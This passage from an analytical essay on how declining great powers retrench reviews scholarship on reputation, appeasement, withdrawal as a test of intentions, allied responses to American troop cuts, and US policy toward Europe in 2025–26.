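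His main historical example of fighting for reputation is seventeenth-century Spain. The Duke of Lerma, chief minister to Philip III, made peace with England in 1604 and a truce with the Dutch rebels in 1609. His successors, above all the Count-Duke of Olivares, thought that prestige held the empire together and that losing one possession would mean losing the next. Spain intervened in Bohemia, renewed the war with the Dutch and fought over the succession in Mantua, in northern Italy. The Italian campaigns took money from the army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628, took towns in the Rhineland and Brabant in 1629, and occupied Pernambuco in Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

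Treisman does not claim this tests his theory. Spain also suffered from plague, drought and economic depression, and the Dutch had their own reasons to resume the war when the truce ended in 1621. The fall in funding is the most telling detail, because it shows one commitment taking money from another while Spain was demonstrating its resolve.

### Do rivals remember who backed down?

Treisman wrote in 2004 that scholars had found only "sketchy evidence" that rivals judge a state irresolute for declining to fight. One of his cases is Britain's acceptance of American demands over Venezuela in 1895–96. France did not conclude from this that Britain would give way everywhere. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy prepared for war and France backed down. But the British navy was much stronger than the French one, so France had good reason to retreat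 whatever it thought of Britain's resolve.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the best-known defence of this view, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders judge an opponent's threats mainly by its present power and its interests in the dispute, and give very little weight to whether it has kept its word before. He drew on records of how leaders judged threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, for instance, set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

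In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo used statistics on militarised disputes to study which countries get challenged in the first place. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than those that had stood firm. They argue that studies of crises miss much of the effect of reputation, because a rival that takes a country's past firmness seriously may never start a crisis with it.

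Both findings could be correct. Suppose ten rivals consider challenging a state each decade and two do so, but after the state backs down, four do. In each of the four crises, the rival's leaders might talk mainly about the local balance of forces. A historian who read all their minutes would find little about the state's past behaviour, even though the number of crises had doubled.

The statistical evidence is also hard to interpret, because states often back down when they are weak, distracted or short of money, and rivals may be responding to that condition rather than to the retreat. Researchers can control for measured military power, but not easily for a divided cabinet or an empty treasury. Even so, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence is a good reason not to dismiss reputation. The larger problem for a government planning a cut is that both studies concern disputes. A state that leaves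 a base nobody has threatened has not backed down to a rival, so neither result applies to it directly.

Observers can also draw different conclusions from the same retreat. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of its marine barracks in Beirut. Osama bin Laden cited the withdrawal in 1996 as a sign of American softness, and Saddam Hussein mentioned Beirut in a speech a few months before he invaded Kuwait. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Treisman cites, Soviet leaders drew no such conclusion. A retreat may therefore hurt a government's reputation with rivals it has hardly considered, even if the rival it worries about most thinks no less of it.

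### Not knowing what would satisfy a rival

Treisman's challengers differ in how much they mind fighting, but the state knows what each of them wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studies a declining state that faces a single rising state and does not know the rising state's aims. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight soon, because it is getting weaker. It can stand firm now or make a concession and see whether the rising state wants more. Standing firm early means fighting from a better position, but the war may be unnecessary. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

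In another example with invented numbers, the declining state would lose 50 in a war now, 65 in a war after one concession, and 80 in a war after two. It loses 10 with each concession. There is a 35 percent chance that one concession will satisfy the rival, a 35 percent chance that it will take two, and a 30 percent chance that nothing will.

A state willing to concede twice before fighting will lose 10 if the first concession works, 20 if the second does, and 100 if neither does. Its average loss is 40.5, which is better than the 50 it would lose by fighting at once. If the first concession fails, the chance that the rival is insatiable rises from 30 to 46 percent. The state should still make the second, because it would then lose another 47 on average, compared with 65 if it went to war. It knows that it must fight only if the second concession fails.

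Three times in ten, this state gives away two positions and then fights the worst of its possible wars. Historians would probably call its government foolish, although it chose the policy with the lowest expected losses. Patience would be less attractive if the state were declining faster, because a later war would be more damaging, or if there were stronger early evidence that the rival's aims were unlimited. If the state initially put the chance that the rival was insatiable above about 41 percent, with the rest split evenly as before, it should fight immediately.

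Powell had Britain in the 1930s in mind, but his explanation fits the case less well than it first appears to. Treisman points out that Neville Chamberlain seems to have recognised the Nazi threat early, and to have become keener on concessions as the evidence of Hitler's ambitions grew. Someone conceding to learn Hitler's aims should have become less keen. Treisman instead emphasises Britain's shortage of forces. In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. In 1934 Chamberlain, then chancellor, had proposed spending less on imperial defence and more on an air force to deter Germany, and had even suggested no longer defending the naval base at Singapore, but the cabinet refused.

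That proposal was retrenchment in Asia to improve security in Europe, and it fits Treisman's theory well. The later concessions to Germany fit less well, because they strengthened the most dangerous of the three rivals. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article in International Security, also rejects the traditional view that Britain naively hoped to satisfy Hitler. It defines appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A government may make such concessions to gain time to rearm. Delay makes sense if the state expects to gain on its rival in the meantime, but the declining state in Powell's model loses by waiting.

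### Withdrawal as a test of intentions

A rising state that plans to overturn the existing order has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a rising state is friendly. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argues that a declining state can make that behaviour more informative by withdrawing from a region.

His model also has a declining state and a rising one, and only the rising one knows whether its intentions are hostile. By withdrawing, the declining state removes constraints on what the rising state can do in the region. The rising state then either tries to change the regional order or leaves it alone. A hostile state is more tempted to act once the constraints are gone, so restraint becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can then oppose a rival that has shown hostility and accommodate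 one that has not.

Suppose the rising state is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. While the declining power's troops are in the region, a friendly state always behaves well and a hostile one does so 90 percent of the time. Observing good behaviour then raises the estimated chance that the state is friendly only from 50 to 53 percent. If the troops leave and a hostile state behaves well just 30 percent of the time, observing the same good behaviour raises that chance to 77 percent.

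The state gets this information at the risk of losing whatever a hostile rival takes from the region. It also has to be strong enough to act on what it learns, which is why Yoder thinks retrenchment gives the most information when a state does it early, while it is still strong. This usefully corrects the habit of treating retrenchment as a last resort. But a state that leaves a region early gives up something it could still have held, and a patient rival might recognize the test and wait. Other rivals may also take the withdrawal as a sign of weakness, a risk that a two-state model leaves out.

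In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder concludes that four historical cases largely support the theory, including Britain's retrenchment in the western hemisphere around 1900 and the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War. He also found that leaders were mostly unaware that withdrawing could teach them anything. They withdrew for other reasons and gained the information incidentally, so the cases cannot show how well a deliberate test would work against a rival who suspected one.

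Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that limited containment, a mild form of opposition short of war, can also reveal a rising state's intentions, as retrenchment can. A hostile state has less reason to pretend to be friendly if it will meet some opposition anyway. A government could therefore learn about its rival by pressing a little harder or by pulling back. The better choice probably depends on what the region is worth and whether the government has the resources to stay there.

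Yoder's approach suits a declining power that is unsure whether its rival is hostile. But if Shifrinson is right that a rising state's conduct depends on whether it needs the declining one, a rival that responds cooperatively to a concession while it needs help might not do so ten years later.

### A laboratory game of rise and decline

These models assume that players calculate coldly. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, put real people into a simplified power shift to see whether economic prospects would change their behaviour. They recruited 296 students at Shandong University in China and paired them at random for 21 rounds. In each pair, the established power began with 80 percent of the pair's strength and the rising power with 20 percent. Three percentage points moved from the established power to the rising power each round, until their positions had reversed.

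In each round the two players divided a sum of money. If both kept the peace, they split it equally. If either challenged, a tenth of the money disappeared, they divided the rest according to strength, and each challenger also paid 1 percent of the original sum. In the first round, the established player could get 71 percent by challenging, compared with 50 percent by keeping the peace. Purely selfish players would fight in the first eight rounds and the last eight, or 76.2 percent of the time, regardless of the size of the sum.

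The researchers varied how that sum changed. For some pairs it started at 30,000 tokens and fell by 1,000 a round, for others it stayed at 20,000, and for the rest it started at 10,000 and rose by 1,000 a round.

| Economic prospects | Rounds with conflict | Established players who challenged in round one |
|---|---|---|
| **Declining** | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| **Constant** | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| **Growing** | 58.4% | 56.0% |

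Conflict differed statistically significantly between declining and growing prospects (p = 0.011), but not between constant and growing prospects (p = 0.333). Strength shifted identically in all three groups, so the shift cannot explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues think established players with growing prospects held back because they hoped for kindness in return later, when there would be more to share. An established player with declining prospects had less to hope for later and more to take now, since challenging in the first round gained 6,300 tokens rather than 2,100.

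Restraint by the stronger player seems to have reduced later conflict. Pairs that fought in the first round had conflict in 78.0 percent of later rounds, compared with 37.7 percent for pairs that began peacefully. Rising players were also about 34 percentage points less likely to challenge in the last eight rounds if the established player had not challenged in the first. Because pairing was random, these rising players were probably not gentler to begin with. But they may have been responding to the established player's conduct over many rounds rather than just the first, because players who began peacefully tended to stay peaceful.

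This result counts against the idea that people always exploit restraint, but the player who showed restraint was visibly strong, so the case is closer to Yoder's early withdrawal than to a retreat by an exhausted state. The experiment also cannot test the chain-store argument, because no third player was watching for signs of weakness.

"Decline" in the three groups means that the sum is shrinking for both players, not relative decline, which every established player suffered. The result suggests that a power losing ground in a growing world is less likely to end up in conflict than one losing ground in a shrinking world. MacDonald and Parent's rankings by share of GDP would not distinguish between these cases. Jiang and colleagues also surveyed 813 Americans, who on average put the chance of conflict between the United States and China over the next decade at 44.5 percent if the world economy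 declined and 31.6 percent if it grew. Those answers show that the idea seems plausible to the public, but they are not evidence about what governments do.

How students behave when playing for an average of 48 yuan (about 11 dollars in purchasing power) is weak evidence of how cabinets would behave, since cabinets answer to voters and generals and can lose far more than a tenth of what is at stake. The rules also left out most of a declining power's options. An established player could only share equally or fight, and could not offer its rival 60 percent, find an ally or give up one position to strengthen another.

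## What allies and rivals do after a withdrawal

A rival that sees troops leave has to consider how local people will respond, as well as the departing power's resolve. Local people may keep cooperating with the power that left, resist any newcomer, or invite one in. This point is central to Graefrath's argument that most withdrawals are safe.

### Authority without troops

In his account, a place is open to rivals only once the great power has lost its authority there, and that authority can remain after its troops leave. The United States, for example, has had authority in Latin America without a permanent garrison, because local governments generally went along with it and knew it could send forces.

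A rival that wants to take over a place the great power has left may have to fight that power, and then has to govern people who preferred the old arrangement. These obstacles disappear if the great power can no longer send forces or if the local population turns against it.

Suppose a rival would gain 20 from taking a place, but would lose 100 in a war with the great power and 10 to local resistance. If the great power withdraws its troops and the rival sees a 30 percent chance that they would return to fight, its expected loss is 40 and it stays out. If it sees a 5 percent chance, its expected loss is 15 and it moves in. But if it would lose 30 to local resistance, its expected loss rises to 35 and it stays out, even though the great power will almost certainly not return.

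The argument therefore depends on how much the withdrawal itself reduces the rival's belief that the troops would return. Gilpin would expect a large drop. Graefrath accepts that observers might take a small withdrawal as the start of a larger one, but thinks this is unlikely while the great power can still fight its way back in.

He expects a power to keep its authority in most cases if it only reduces its garrison or leaves a reliable local government in charge. If it also reduces its economic and diplomatic involvement, the result depends on how much of that involvement remains. Leaving completely always gives rivals an opening. Even then, he argues, nation-states threatened with outside control have historically resisted it, and the benefits of leaving may exceed the losses.

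Graefrath says that few modern attempts to hand control to a local government have failed, because great powers attempt this only when they are almost certain it will work. After the Second World War, for example, American leaders wanted to bring all their troops home from Europe but kept them there because Western Europe was too weak to face the Soviet Union alone. This selectiveness makes the record less useful to a declining power. A state that leaves because it has run out of money may not be able to wait for a reliable successor, and could do much worse than the states that waited.

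### Korea, Romania and Western Europe

Graefrath illustrates his argument with three withdrawals. In the first, President Nixon wanted to save money after the Vietnam War had pushed the American defence budget to $81 billion in 1969. He hoped at first to withdraw all American troops from South Korea, but Seoul pleaded that its army was far from ready to stop the North. In the spring of 1970, the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 troops. To compensate, it promised to withdraw no more, guaranteed in writing that it would help if the North attacked, and offered $3 billion in additional military aid between 1970 and 1975. According to Graefrath, Soviet leaders saw no opportunity in the withdrawal because South Korea was still plainly under American protection.

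The Soviet Union withdrew all its troops from Romania, but its army remained close enough to return. In the early postwar years, Soviet garrisons in countries such as Romania had reached one soldier for every ten to twenty local people. By 1955 the Soviet government wanted a more sustainable arrangement, and the last troops left in the summer of 1958. American officials later recalled thinking the move unimportant, and diplomats in Bucharest reported that few Romanians expected much to change.

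The Romanian case looks less successful over a longer period, because the Soviet Union lost much of its influence over Romanian foreign policy within ten years of withdrawing its troops. In 1968 Romania refused to join the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia and publicly condemned it, which would have been far harder with Soviet divisions in the country. Graefrath is right that no rival moved in, since Romania stayed in the Warsaw Pact and the United States did not take control of it.

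In Western Europe, the average number of American troops fell from about 312,000 in 1986–90 to about 109,000 in 1996–2000. Washington had large deficits and wanted Europeans to do more, including paying for much of Eastern Europe's recovery. It also supported European integration, which soon produced a single currency and common policies on defence and foreign affairs. The political scientist David Lake thinks American authority in Europe was waning by then. Graefrath agrees that it weakened but points out that NATO, the American guarantee and a large garrison remained. This was also the easiest of the three tests, since the Soviet Union, the one rival that might have exploited the withdrawal, had just collapsed.

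Graefrath calls the cases "plausibility probes", preliminary checks on whether a theory deserves a rigorous test. He presents them as successes, so they show that a great power can withdraw without rivals gaining, but not how often this happens. They are also weak evidence about declining powers, because the Soviet economy was growing fast in the 1950s and the United States had no equal in the 1990s. He includes no case study of abandonment, the type of withdrawal he considers most dangerous.

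South Vietnam would have been a harder test of Graefrath's theory. The last American combat troops left in 1973, North Vietnam conquered the country in 1975, and by the end of the decade the Soviet navy was using the former American base at Cam Ranh Bay. Graefrath could say that American authority there had collapsed, which is surely true. But a government planning a withdrawal needs to know beforehand whether its authority will survive, and the theory can't be proved wrong if scholars judge authority by whether a rival later moved in.

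The Romanian evidence is better in this respect. Before the withdrawal, Western intelligence analysts judged that it would matter less than a settlement allowing the Soviet satellites at least to be neutral. They based this on Moscow's political control, and correctly expected no opening for the West.

### The case for staying

Brooks and colleagues argue that by leaving Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, the United States would give up commitments that deter states that might try to dominate a region and make allies feel safe enough not to arm in ways that frighten their neighbours. Washington can also use its protection to restrain allies. In 2002–03 and again in 2007–08, for example, it openly opposed Taiwanese moves to change the island's status, while criticising China's military build-up and strengthening its defence ties with Taiwan.

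Many supporters of withdrawal argue that conquest has become so expensive that the major states of Europe and Asia could keep the peace by themselves. Brooks and colleagues object that this assumes states care only about security. They argue that governments also want prestige and status, and may compete for them even when nobody threatens their territory. If this is right, a region could become dangerous without American troops even though every country in it would be safer if none of them competed.

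Nobody knows what would happen if the United States withdrew, and regional experts disagree. In 2012 few experts expected great power competition to return to Europe, while many were pessimistic about East Asia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while the United States was still in NATO, makes the judgement about Europe look much too optimistic.

In *The Folly of Retrenchment*, Thomas Wright (2020) makes a similar case with more emphasis on emboldened rivals. He notes that Russia had invaded two neighbours since 2008, neither of them in NATO, and thinks it might test the Baltic states by means short of open war if they lost American protection. In Asia, he expects Japan would have to arm against China on its own, which would strain its relations with South Korea. A regional conflict might then draw the United States back in, at greater cost than if it had stayed.

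Russia's attacks on Georgia and Ukraine are evidence that it attacks unprotected neighbours more readily than protected ones. Neither country ever had an American guarantee to lose, so the attacks are weaker evidence of how Russia would treat a country whose protector had just left. That country might have spent decades building an army with American help, or might have neglected its army because it felt protected.

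Wright's better evidence comes from Iraq, where he thinks the withdrawal of American forces under President Obama, together with diplomatic neglect of Baghdad, contributed to the rise of the Islamic State. American forces went back in 2014. Under Graefrath's argument about great power rivals, this would not be a rival's gain, but the United States still had to pay for a second campaign. A government estimating its net saving from withdrawal should include the chance of having to return, whether or not a rival great power is the cause.

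Wright supports some cuts. He wanted the United States to leave Afghanistan, where it still had about 13,000 troops, and to narrow its military aims in the Middle East. He objects to people extending their justified frustration with that region to Europe and Asia, where he thinks American policy has clear purposes and strong partners. His view is compatible with much of Graefrath's. They disagree most about ending alliances, the kind of withdrawal for which Graefrath offers the least evidence.

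Wright also worries that withdrawal might not last. He cites 2019 polls in which almost three-quarters of Americans thought alliances made the country safer, and expects that a backlash would leave policy alternating between withdrawal and return. Allies and rivals would then find it harder to predict what the United States would do, and might miscalculate even if either policy, pursued steadily, would have been safe.

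Brooks and colleagues also fear that withdrawal would set off a nuclear cascade, in which Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia might each build a bomb and put pressure on their neighbours to do the same. Some supporters of withdrawal think this would stabilise those regions, because nuclear states would deter one another. Brooks and colleagues answer that this depends on nearly every government being rational, cautious and in control of its weapons, which becomes harder to believe as the number of nuclear states grows from nine to twenty or more. Wright adds that nuclear neighbours would have very little time to respond to a warning of attack.

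Past predictions of nuclear proliferation cascades have been too pessimistic. *Preventing Nuclear Proliferation and Reassuring America's Allies* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2021) recounts that in the early 1960s American intelligence officials expected ten to fifteen nuclear powers by the mid-1970s. The likely newcomers included Australia, West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. None of the six built a bomb, which the Chicago Council credits to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But most of them were also under American protection throughout, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

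### Four allies in the 1960s and 1970s

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, has studied what allies did when the United States partly withdrew. *Balancing Act* (Priebe, Pollmann and colleagues, 2025) summarises the longer report, *Anticipating Allies' Responses to U.S. Retrenchment*, which covers West Germany from 1960 to 1970, and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan from 1969, when Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defence.

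| Ally | American troops | The ally's own defence | Dealings with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **West Germany** | Over 250,000 in the mid-1960s, about 210,000 by 1970 | No increase in spending | Outreach to Eastern Europe under a new government |
| **South Korea** | About 60,000, then about 40,000 | Spending rose from $283 million (1969) to $552 million (1974) | Brief and unsuccessful talks with the North |
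| **Japan** | About 85,000 (1969), about 48,000 (1975) | Spending rose 53 percent in real terms, 1969–76 | Better relations with China |
| **Taiwan** | At least 9,000 around 1969, almost none by 1978 | Spending rose | In practice gave up plans to invade the mainland |

All four allies first tried to prevent or limit the withdrawal. South Korea ran an illegal operation to influence members of Congress. None aligned with a rival, and all tried to stay close to the United States. This counts against Gilpin's prediction that allies of a weakening power seek deals with the rising one, although these allies had little reason to think the United States was finished.

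Priebe and colleagues find that three of the four allies raised their defence spending, as supporters of withdrawal would expect. West Germany did not, partly because its economy slowed and partly because its leaders believed the United States would defend them anyway in its own interest. Japan's increase was modest compared with its exceptionally fast economic growth.

West Germany agreed in 1961 to buy American weapons to offset the cost of keeping American troops there. Washington insisted on those payments even when Bonn struggled to afford them, and announced several troop cuts without consulting it. This inflexibility helped to bring down the German government that was trying to pay. Priebe and colleagues recommend involving allies in planning how to carry out a withdrawal, though they recognise that governments prefer secrecy because allies who know about a cut early have longer to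 lobby against it.

Taiwan is the case closest to abandonment. The United States withdrew all its troops, ended the defence treaty and recognised the government in Beijing. American military aid to Taiwan, including credits, fell from more than $250 million in 1970 to about $20 million in 1978. China did not invade, and Taiwan reorganised its forces to defend the island. But Congress kept some American involvement through the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, and China posed little immediate threat at the time. Beijing also wanted American help against the Soviet Union, so Shifrinson's theory would predict Chinese restraint. Taiwan's survival is therefore only moderate evidence that a power can safely leave an exposed ally.

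The other three cases share this difficulty. The United States was improving relations with Moscow and Beijing while it reduced its forces, so allies lost some protection just as the danger was probably falling. Japan improved relations with China because Washington had already done so. Allies might behave quite differently when a state withdraws while its rivals are becoming more hostile.

The findings also depend on which allies are studied. *America's Alliances After Trump* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, covers a wider group, including Thailand, which was due to lose 16,000 American troops. It argues that Nixon's policy began a "profound realignment" in Asia, and quotes allies who complained that America's will to uphold the international order was weakening. Thailand opened diplomatic relations with China in July 1975, a few months after South Vietnam fell.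 The four allies in RAND's study stayed loyal, but other partners in the region evidently hedged. Japan and South Korea may have still believed in American protection because so much of it remained in place.

### What South Korea did with less protection

South Korea was the most exposed of the four allies and responded most strongly. In 1968, North Korean commandos attacked the presidential residence, and the United States refused to retaliate. Two years later, American troops began to leave. South Korean leaders were also angry because they had sent soldiers to fight in Vietnam and thought the United States had not properly consulted them.

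The aid that Graefrath treats as compensation did not last. Spread over five years, the promised $3 billion comes to $600 million a year, about what South Korea had received in 1969. Military aid peaked at nearly $650 million in 1972. Priebe and colleagues report that it fell from $602 million in 1969 to $88 million in 1974, as Washington moved from grants to loans for buying American equipment. The promise may have calmed Seoul during the withdrawal, but South Korea soon had to replace much of the money.

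South Korea took several years to make up for the fall in American aid. In 1969 that aid and South Korea's own defence spending totalled $885 million. By 1974 South Korea had almost doubled its spending, but the total, not counting new loans, was $640 million, or 28 percent less. By 1977 its own spending had reached about $1 billion, more than the 1969 total. A power that hands over a commitment should expect a similar gap and plan to cover it, even when the ally is willing and its economy is growing fast.

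South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme and, according to Brooks and colleagues, arranged to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium, a material used in bombs. In April 1975 the United States pressed Seoul to cancel the programme and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that year Seoul indicated it would have to resume work if it lost the protection of American nuclear weapons. Priebe and colleagues say it gave up the programme, after some resistance, under intense pressure from the Ford administration. Taiwan also scaled back a nuclear programme because Washington demanded it.

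Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. A limited withdrawal did lead a frightened ally to seek nuclear weapons, as Brooks and Wright would expect, but Washington was able to stop it because South Korea still had a great deal of American protection to lose. A power that had already left completely would have had much less leverage. The episode therefore supports partial withdrawal over abandonment, at least where the ally could build nuclear weapons.

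American officials discouraged allied nuclear programmes by assuring allies that the remaining commitments were firm, but those assurances sometimes reduced the pressure on allies to spend more on conventional forces. A declining power wants its ally to feel insecure enough to strengthen its conventional forces but secure enough not to build nuclear weapons. There may be a range in which both are true, but it is probably narrow for a country with an enemy on its border.

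### American troops and the risk of war

The regional cases involve a handful of countries. O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues (2018), in *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, looked for wider patterns in statistics on American deployments and conflicts since the Second World War. On average, wars between states were less likely where American troops were nearby, but low-level disputes, such as threats and displays of force, were more likely.

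Allies with American troops nearby started fewer disputes. This supports Brooks and colleagues' argument that Washington restrains its partners, and counts against the claim in the Cato Institute's *Do US Bases Overseas Create Peace* that bases encourage "reckless driving" by allies. But when a country hosted a large American force, potential adversaries of the United States started more serious disputes, though still short of war. The United States also started more disputes when it had troops in the area.

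Part of this pattern may reflect where the United States sends its soldiers. If it sends them where it expects trouble, those places will have more disputes even if the troops cause none, and the troops will look worse at preventing war than they are. But the United States also keeps troops for decades in stable, friendly countries that would probably have stayed at peace without them, which would make troops look better than they are. The report warns, in a passage quoted in Code and Dagger's *A Big Question*, that its results are averages and that particular cases may differ. A low average risk of war near American bases does not show what would happen if one of those bases closed.

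If the pattern is causal, a withdrawal would tend to reduce minor confrontations but make a major war more likely. In an invented example, removing troops prevents two small disputes a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, but raises the annual chance of a war causing 1,000 units from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The withdrawal therefore prevents 2 units of harm a year and adds an expected 3. Most observers would notice only that the region had become quieter, because the additional war would occur on average less than once in three hundred years.

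MacDonald and Parent find that declining powers get into fewer disputes, but counting disputes could make withdrawal look safer than it is. This would happen if deploying fewer troops reduces the number of small disputes but slightly raises the risk of a large war.

The kind of force matters as well. RAND's *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* finds the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, particularly when they are near a potential adversary but not right on its border. Tank units are slow to move back across an ocean, so an enemy can be fairly sure that those already in the region will fight and that those at home will arrive late. A state that wants to cut costs without losing much deterrence should perhaps cut other forces first, or units directly on a frontier. In Korea, the United States reduced its presence in the demilitarised zone after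 1969 so that its soldiers would be less likely to face immediate attack and its leaders would have time to decide what to do, though Seoul may have preferred to keep American soldiers where a North Korean attack could not avoid them.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has made these questions practical again. Its December 2025 National Security Strategy gave priority to the Western Hemisphere and called on wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions. The administration calls its aim in Europe "NATO 3.0". RAND's July 2026 commentary *How to Deliver on NATO 3.0* describes a plan in which Europeans would take primary responsibility for their conventional defence while the United States moved resources elsewhere and pursued diplomacy with Russia.

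The American military posture in Europe has changed more slowly than the rhetoric suggested. In October 2025 the US Army announced that a brigade based mainly in Romania would go home without a replacement. But RAND's commentary says that the administration's other policies have delayed changes. One of those policies is military operations against Iran, which rely on a robust American presence at European bases, so Washington cannot easily close those bases during the campaign.

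This is not yet retrenchment by the definition used here, because NATO 3.0 would redirect resources to other priorities rather than lower the total cost of foreign policy, and operations against Iran add to that cost. Within Europe alone, the plan resembles Graefrath's milder types of withdrawal, because the United States would reduce its forces but remain in the alliance. Its involvement has not fallen in other respects, however. The same commentary says Washington has imposed tariffs on its allies, sought territory from them and intervened in their domestic politics.

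Those demands may be riskier than the troop cuts. If Graefrath is right, a great power that loses local acceptance can lose its authority even while its soldiers remain. According to RAND's commentary, American policies have eroded the sense of shared interests that the partnership needs and complicated European rearmament. Nixon paired his troop cuts with aid and written guarantees, whereas pairing cuts with tariffs and territorial claims gives allies reasons to doubt the protection that remains. The commentary recommends that Washington drop these competing aims and continue to reduce its military role in Europe.

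European governments have promised to spend more on defence. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members set a target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 percent for core defence. It is hard to say how much of this is a response to American policy, because Russia's war in Ukraine gave European governments a strong reason to rearm anyway. South Korea's experience suggests that willing allies can raise spending quickly, but West Germany's suggests that a weak economy, or a belief that the United States will stay regardless, could hold it back.

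Priebe and colleagues warn against applying the Cold War cases too directly. American allies trade far more with China today than they did with their rivals then, and European countries have less to fear from the Chinese military than China's neighbours do. The Europeans might therefore move away from Washington on China while remaining allies against Russia. Japan faces a much greater threat from China than it did in the 1970s, so it would probably respond to American cuts by arming faster and seeking closer ties with its neighbours.

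The effect on rivals is the hardest to judge so far. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, three years before the cuts began, so the invasion cannot be a response to them. If Russia tests a NATO member in the next few years, critics of withdrawal will blame the cuts, and supporters will point to the tariffs, the quarrels over territory or the forces committed against Iran. Separating these causes would require evidence of what Russian leaders expected before they acted, which may not become public for decades. Allied behaviour should be easier to assess, but it will take years, since South Korea needed more than five years to replace the support it lost and European governments have given themselves until 2035.

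## How a power gets out of a commitment

A government can decide to give up a commitment and still be paying for it years later. Its ally may be too weak to take over, its rival may refuse to settle, or nobody at home may accept the loss. In *Security With Solvency*, a doctoral thesis on American retrenchment, Robison (2019) argues that retrenchment fails when a state cannot extricate itself from its commitments, because it then frees no resources for more serious threats.

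### Three exits

Robison describes three ways a state can get out of a commitment. It can hand its responsibilities to a like-minded ally, settle with the rival it was guarding against, or abandon the commitment regardless of the consequences.

A declining power can free resources by handing a commitment to an ally, settling with a rival, or abandoning the commitment. A handover saves only as much as the ally can take on, and the departing power often provides aid in the meantime. A settlement leaves less work to do for as long as the rival keeps its side of the bargain. Abandonment is the quickest exit and needs no foreign government's consent, but the state loses whatever the commitment protected, and its leaders have to survive the blame.

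Robison examines two American withdrawals, from Southeast Asia between 1969 and 1975 and from the Middle East between 2009 and 2015. He argues that the outcomes depended on whether allies were available, how rapprochement with rivals turned out, and whether leaders could abandon an interest.

The United States used all three exits in Southeast Asia. Nixon first tried to build up the South Vietnamese army until it could replace more than half a million American troops. He also sought better relations with China. In 1970 his government stopped planning to fight major wars in Europe and Asia at the same time, which was less risky once China was no longer an enemy. When the South Vietnamese army collapsed in 1975, Congress refused President Ford's request for more aid and the country fell. The handover had failed, which was a disaster for South Vietnam, but the exit was successful by the test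 of freeing resources because American troops did not go back.

The American exit from the Middle East was less complete. The last American troops left Iraq in December 2011 and handed its security to an Iraqi army that lost Mosul to the Islamic State in June 2014. A settlement with Iran came only in July 2015 and covered little beyond its nuclear programme. Washington was also unwilling to abandon its Gulf allies. It still freed most of the troops it had committed to Iraq, with over 140,000 there at the start of 2009 and only a few thousand in 2015. A state can therefore save most of the money without getting out completely, at least until the next crisis.

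Robison also finds that retrenchment is more likely to succeed than fail, but two cases from one very rich country are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

### Finding a successor

Haynes (2012) argues in *Decline and Devotion* that a declining state will leave a region voluntarily only when it has a suitable successor there. The successor must see the same threats as the departing power, or it will direct its forces at someone else. It must also have the forces to keep order, because a weak successor will lose even if it is loyal.

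*Decline and Devolution* (Haynes 2014) argues that declining states should start to leave a region earlier if they have a good successor there, and leave faster if the region matters less to their own security. A state may accept a mediocre successor in a minor region, but would hesitate to hand over a vital one even to a very capable ally. MacDonald and Parent mostly welcome the argument in their published response.

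The word "only" in the dissertation is harder to accept, because one of its four cases is the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe, where it is difficult to name a successor that saw the same threats as Moscow. Robison's third exit applies to states in this position. An insolvent state often cannot wait for a good successor, so Haynes's rule probably describes mild decline better than severe decline.

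### What makes leaving easier

In *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024), MacDonald and Parent apply the four conditions from their 2018 book to the region.

| Condition | Retrenchment is more likely when | The Middle East in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Available allies** | Local states can and will contain rising powers | Favourable |
| **Independent commitments** | Leaving one place does not endanger the others | Favourable |
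| **Profitability of conquest** | Defence is easier than attack, so rivals gain little by invading | Favourable |
| **Rank** | The state ranks low and fears dropping out of the great powers | Unfavourable, because the United States ranks first |

In the book's historical cases, great powers with three or four favourable conditions always retrenched, while those with two or fewer did so 44 to 67 percent of the time. No single condition predicts much by itself. The dataset has only 16 cases, so the groups must be small. The percentages show how often states chose to retrench, not how often they benefited.

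In the book, the third condition was whether the declining state feared an invasion of its own territory. It has since become whether rivals could conquer the places the state leaves. The answers can differ, as they did before 1914, when Britain had little fear of invasion but a German army could cross Belgium in weeks.

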